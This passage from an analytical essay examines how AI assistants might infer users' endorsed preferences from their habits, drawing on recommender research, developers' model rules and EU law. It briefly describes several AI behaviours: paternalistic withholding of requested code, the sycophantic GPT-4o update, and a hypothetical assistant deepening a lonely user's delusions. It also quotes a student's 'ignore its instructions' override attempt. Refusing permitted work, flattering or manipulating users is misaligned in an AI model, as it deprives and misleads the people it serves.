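The designer also has to specify which behaviors influence which others, and the results depend heavily on this. In an earlier version of the model, clicking was assumed not to influence pressing the button. But people often looked at a tweet before deciding they wanted fewer like it, so clicking seemed to be a sign of dislike. The estimates were 0.32 for a click and only 0.57 for a reply. In the simplest version, where value was the only link between behaviors, most of the estimated probabilities were negative, which is impossible.

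Milli and colleagues judged the final version of their model partly by whether its ranking looked reasonable. That is a sensible check, but because the ranking helped them choose the model, it is weak evidence that the model is right. They recommend comparing such estimates with surveys, and reconsidering the measure if more users complain or leave once a recommender relies on it, but the Twitter study did neither.

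The choice of anchor also determines what "value" means. The researchers rejected Twitter's "favorite" button as the anchor because people used it to bookmark tweets or to end conversations. "See less often" is clearer, but people press it in the moment. Someone who enjoys gossip every evening but regrets it at weekends may never press the button, and the model would then estimate that she values gossip.

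An anchor for endorsed preferences would have to be collected when the user is calmer. The student's assistant might ask after her exam whether she would want the same kind of help again, and treat "no" as the anchor. With answers from enough students, the model might estimate that those who retype a program tend to stand by the help they got, while those who paste it unchanged tend not to. But these estimates would be averages, so two students who both paste their programs would get the same one, even if only one of them regretted the help.

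### What return visits can show

In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) use the timing of users' return visits to look for lasting value. In their model, an interaction can bring a user back by creating an urge for more, which fades quickly, or by being useful, which has a longer effect. Because the timing differs, the two effects can be estimated separately, and a recommender can then favor items that bring users back because they were useful.

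Suppose the urge to return halves every six hours after a visit, and the effect of the visit's usefulness halves every two weeks. After two days, less than half a percent of the urge remains, but about 91 percent of the effect of usefulness remains. A user who comes back after two days is probably not acting on the urge.

She may still be acting on a habit. The phone experiment by Allcott and colleagues showed that habits can last for weeks, about as long as value does in this example. A model that only separates fast effects from slow ones would count both habit and lasting social pressure as value.

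Many researchers nevertheless treat a user's return as a sign of benefit. According to *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of Netflix, higher retention "should reflect greater consumer welfare". This is plausible for a service that people can easily cancel, and a deliberate decision to renew is better evidence than an automatic visit. But fewer visits don't always mean less value. In the model from *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022), good enough recommendations make visits more frequent, but interest falls with extended use. A user might therefore visit less often because she has had too much of something she likes.

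Successful tutoring can reduce return visits. If the student learned to write sorting programs herself, she would have less reason to open the assistant the next evening, and a system that inferred value from her return visits would wrongly conclude that the tutoring had failed.

### Whether a question is worth asking

The assistant could ask the student directly. After forty sessions, on the rates assumed earlier, there was a 0.54 chance that she endorsed learning and a 0.46 chance that she endorsed getting solutions. Suppose it now asks what it should do by default until her exam. A student who endorses learning answers "hints first" with probability 0.8, and one who endorses solutions gives that answer with probability 0.3, perhaps because it sounds better. If she says "hints first", the chance that she endorses learning becomes

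(0.54 × 0.8) / (0.54 × 0.8 + 0.46 × 0.3) ≈ 0.76

If she says "solutions first", there is a 0.75 chance that she endorses solutions.

Let the payoff be 1 if the assistant's default matches what she endorses and 0 if it doesn't. If the assistant doesn't ask, its best guess is hints, with an expected payoff of 0.538 (the 0.54 above, to three places). If it asks and follows her answer, the expected payoff is 0.538 × 0.8 + 0.462 × 0.7 ≈ 0.754. Asking is therefore worthwhile if the interruption lowers her payoff by less than about 0.22.

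The gain comes from students who endorse solutions and say so, since the assistant would otherwise have given them hints. The loss comes from students who endorse learning but answer "solutions first". If a is the chance that a student who endorses learning says "hints first", and b is the chance that a student who endorses solutions says it, then

gain from asking = 0.462(1 − b) − 0.538(1 − a)

| a | b | Chance that she endorses learning after "hints first" | Highest cost at which asking is worthwhile |
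|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.01 |

In the last row, almost everyone gives the respectable answer, so the question is hardly worth asking. Wording it better could therefore help more than collecting a longer log.

These payoffs are for a single session. If her answer sets the default for the next 20 sessions, the total gain from asking in the original example is about 4.3. The assistant should ask unless one question would annoy her more than four evenings of the wrong kind of help would. If it asked again every evening, the question would annoy her 20 times.

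If the assistant had started with a 0.9 chance that she endorsed learning, the chance would still be 0.72 after she answered "solutions first", and hints would remain the better guess. An assistant that followed the arithmetic would ask her what to do and then ignore her answer. But her answer is an instruction about her own homework as well as evidence about what she endorses, so a designer shouldn't use these probabilities to decide whether the assistant obeys it. They can still be used to decide whether the assistant should ask.

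### Five responses to the same request

At 11:05 p.m. the student types that she needs a sorting program, just the code, by midnight. The designer could choose among these policies:

| Policy | What the assistant does | When it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the present request | Writes the program | She has no deadline and will regret not having tried |
| Follow the standing goal | Gives a hint and withholds the program | She misses the deadline, or no longer has the goal |
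| Ask | Checks whether she wants a hint or a solution | She has just told it |
| Offer both | Shows a hint, with the program one click away | She clicks without reading the hint |
| Decline to store the habit | Writes the program and saves no note about it | She has to repeat preferences that nobody would question |

The last policy can be combined with any of the others, because it concerns what the assistant infers from tonight's request about later evenings, not what it does tonight. The assistant can write the program without recording that she prefers complete solutions.

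OpenAI now makes a similar distinction in its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it wants its models to behave. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model shouldn't save a request made in one context as a lasting preference unless the user says so. It should also keep what the user said separate from what it inferred. Inferred preferences must never override an explicit instruction from someone with equal or greater authority.

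The assistant has good reason to require more evidence before saving the note than before granting the request. If writing the program tonight is a mistake, she loses the practice from one exercise, but a mistaken note affects every later session in which the assistant retrieves it and may lead to new requests that seem to confirm it. The assistant can save harmless preferences, such as a choice of programming language, without this extra evidence.

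Offering both a hint and the program is sensible when a request leaves room for it. Suppose a hint with the program one click away is worth 0.7 to the student, whichever kind of help she endorses. That is better than guessing, which is worth 0.54, and better than asking every evening if each question reduces the value of the help by more than about 0.05. Asking once and using the answer as the default for weeks would be better still. The combined answer may be worth less than 0.7 to a student who is tempted by the program, because she can always open it.

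The assistant could therefore follow clear requests and offer both kinds of help when she types only "sorting program". Tonight she asked for just the code, so it should give her that. It could ask about the pattern once, on a free afternoon, and store no preference for solutions until she confirms one.

Withholding the solution is easier to defend when somebody else has legitimately set the rule. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) describes a math tutor whose developer has told it to give a ninth-grade student only hints. The student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the dimensions of a garden. Because the developer's rule takes precedence over the student's demand, the tutor in OpenAI's preferred reply offers to work through the problem with her and asks how she would turn the description into an equation.

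A school can have good reasons to provide such a tutor, but the rule reflects what the school wants and isn't evidence of what the student endorses. If a general assistant withheld a program from an adult because of something she once said, it would have neither a school's authority nor her agreement.

### Paternalism and rules that users set

Critics can object that an assistant should not protect an adult from her own requests, because it has information about only a small part of her life and no authority to act as her guardian. The company that makes it chooses how to describe her habits, what to ask about them and what happens after she answers. One company's view of a good life could therefore influence millions of people, who would notice only that their assistants had become slightly less willing to do what they ask.

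The best reply is that the user should set the rule and be able to revoke it. If the student writes "hints first until the exam", the assistant is carrying out her decision when it gives her a hint. People make similar arrangements when they ask a friend to hide their cigarettes. But this reply works only if the student made the decision herself, and a rule she accepted by clicking through a welcome screen is mostly the designer's decision.

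Deciding how she can revoke the rule is also difficult. If she can cancel it by typing "just the code", it will fail on exactly the evenings it was meant for. But if she can't cancel it at all, the assistant will refuse her present request because of an earlier one, even though she may know something on Wednesday that she didn't know on Sunday.

She could settle this by deciding in advance how firm the rule should be. The assistant might wait ten minutes before showing a solution. With a midnight deadline, she could tolerate that wait at 11:05 but not at 11:55. She could also allow herself immediate exceptions but delay permanent changes until the next day. Weak rules like these will sometimes fail to stop her, but they do less damage than strict ones if her plan was a mistake.

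This arrangement still gives her Sunday plans some power over her Wednesday choices. A critic who thinks only the present choice counts will reject it, but would have to explain why she shouldn't be free to set such a rule, since setting it was a choice too.

The objection is weaker against defaults than against refusals. If she types only "sorting program", the assistant has to respond somehow, and complete code would influence her habits as much as a hint would. A designer who gave everyone hints because hints are good for people would be acting paternalistically, but only mildly if users could change the default with one sentence.

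### What developers have committed to

Both Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules that bear on the student's case. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic wants its assistant, Claude, to behave. It states that "acceptable forms of reliance are those that a person would endorse on reflection". It gives the example of someone who asks for a piece of code and may not want to learn how to write it. The situation is different if she has said she wants to improve her own abilities, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in her interest.

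By this standard, Claude shouldn't keep supplying programs as if the student had never made her remark about learning. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives. If a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it that way. They also warn Claude against assuming too much about what people "really" want, and describe moralizing as disrespectful. The natural reading is that Claude may remind the student of her goal and should then write the program if she still wants it.

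The constitution has no rule for weighing one remark against 34 requests, or for deciding when the remark is too old to count. This is partly deliberate. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment because rigid rules lead to bad results in situations nobody foresaw, and they accept that this makes behavior harder to predict and evaluate. The student therefore can't predict on which evenings they will get a reminder.

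OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI explains that more capable models need good judgment in situations that their instructions don't address. It wants its models to be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected and doing work that they can rely on.

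*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage from OpenAI on conflicts between habits and endorsements. OpenAI writes that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" wastes its abilities where people most need them, but a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants replaces that person's judgment with its own. OpenAI wants the model to consider how the person might respond to relevant information or a chance to think, and to raise such points when appropriate. For example, it might help someone reconsider an angry email. It should not treat its prediction of what the person would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

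This rules out using the student's 0.76 to conclude that she has chosen hints tonight. Even if the assistant were 99 percent sure that she endorsed learning, that wouldn't mean she had chosen them. Anthropic's rule leaves a little more room for inference, since it allows Claude to judge that some reliance isn't in a person's interest. In practice, both rules seem to favor giving her the program and perhaps mentioning her goal.

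The Model Spec also ranks instructions by who gave them, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. That settles the case of the math tutor, but it helps less when both instructions come from the same user. "Hints first until the exam" and "just the code" are both explicit, and the ranking doesn't give her Sunday instruction priority over her Wednesday one. Mowshowitz argues that many of the new examples have answers that are obvious for several reasons at once, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A conflict between one person's standing rule and her latest request would make a more useful example.

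Users can check at least part of what OpenAI has promised. KIberblick reports that a model should give full and correct answers to questions about how it used personal context. The student could ask the model why it gave her a complete program instead of a hint, and compare the answer with her saved memories.

Published rules describe how developers intend their models to behave, and models don't always follow them. OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick points out. *SpecEval* (2025) reports gaps in consistency of up to 20 percent in tests of 16 models from six developers on more than 100 statements from such rules. Other models wrote the test prompts and judged the answers. Models have changed a great deal since then. The student's case would be hard to test this way, because a judge would need to know what she endorsed.

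### Commercial incentives and European law

Companies have financial reasons to prefer habits to endorsements when the two conflict. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* measures the value of Netflix's recommender by the extra engagement it generates, because engagement correlates with retention, which matters to the firm. An assistant that gives hints first may lose the student to a competitor that gives her the code, or because she learns enough to stop needing it.

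The incentive depends on how a company earns money. Advertising rewards time spent, and charging for each request rewards more requests. Under a flat monthly fee, extra use costs the company money, but the company still benefits when people feel they can't do without the product. Employers and schools that pay for an assistant may care more about what people can do afterward, though an employer may also be happy for staff to depend on a tool that makes them faster.

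These incentives don't always conflict with what users endorse. Some platforms kept more users in the long run after they gave less weight to clicks, and a user who feels better off has a reason to renew. Askell and colleagues write that Claude is central to Anthropic's commercial success, but that the company wants it to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, someone people return to for the value they get and not out of compulsion. Return visits alone aren't enough to tell whether Anthropic is keeping that commitment.

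The pressure to favor habits over endorsements is greatest when a product decision has to rest on evidence that is quick to collect. OpenAI went ahead with the sycophantic GPT-4o update because users in a trial liked it, and withdrew it within days. A company could make its promises easier to check by publishing delayed evaluations alongside its usage figures. It could also report how many people set a rule for themselves and still wanted it a month later, and count a fall in use among them as a success.

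The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) covers parts of this problem. Its definition of profiling includes automated processing of personal data to analyze or predict someone's preferences, interests or behavior, such as an assistant's inference that a student prefers complete solutions. She can ask for a copy of her data, have inaccurate data corrected, and object to the profiling if the company justifies it by its own legitimate interests. The regulation has stricter rules for fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, but choosing between a hint and a program would hardly have such effects.

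The Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of their recommendations that doesn't use profiling. It also prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users. Legislators wrote these rules mainly for feeds, shops and search results, and the rules fit private conversations less well.

The AI Act (2024) applies to assistants more directly. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior, if the techniques seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation in ways that cause such harm. An assistant that deliberately deepened a lonely user's delusions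 to keep him talking might break these rules, but one that went along with a student's habit of asking for finished homework almost certainly wouldn't.

None of these laws requires a company to find out whether users endorse the habits it learns from. The right to correct inaccurate data comes closest, but it would be awkward to apply to the note "User prefers complete solutions". The company could say the note is accurate because 34 of the student's 40 requests were for complete solutions. The student could reply that the note is wrong about what she prefers, even though it matches what she asked for.
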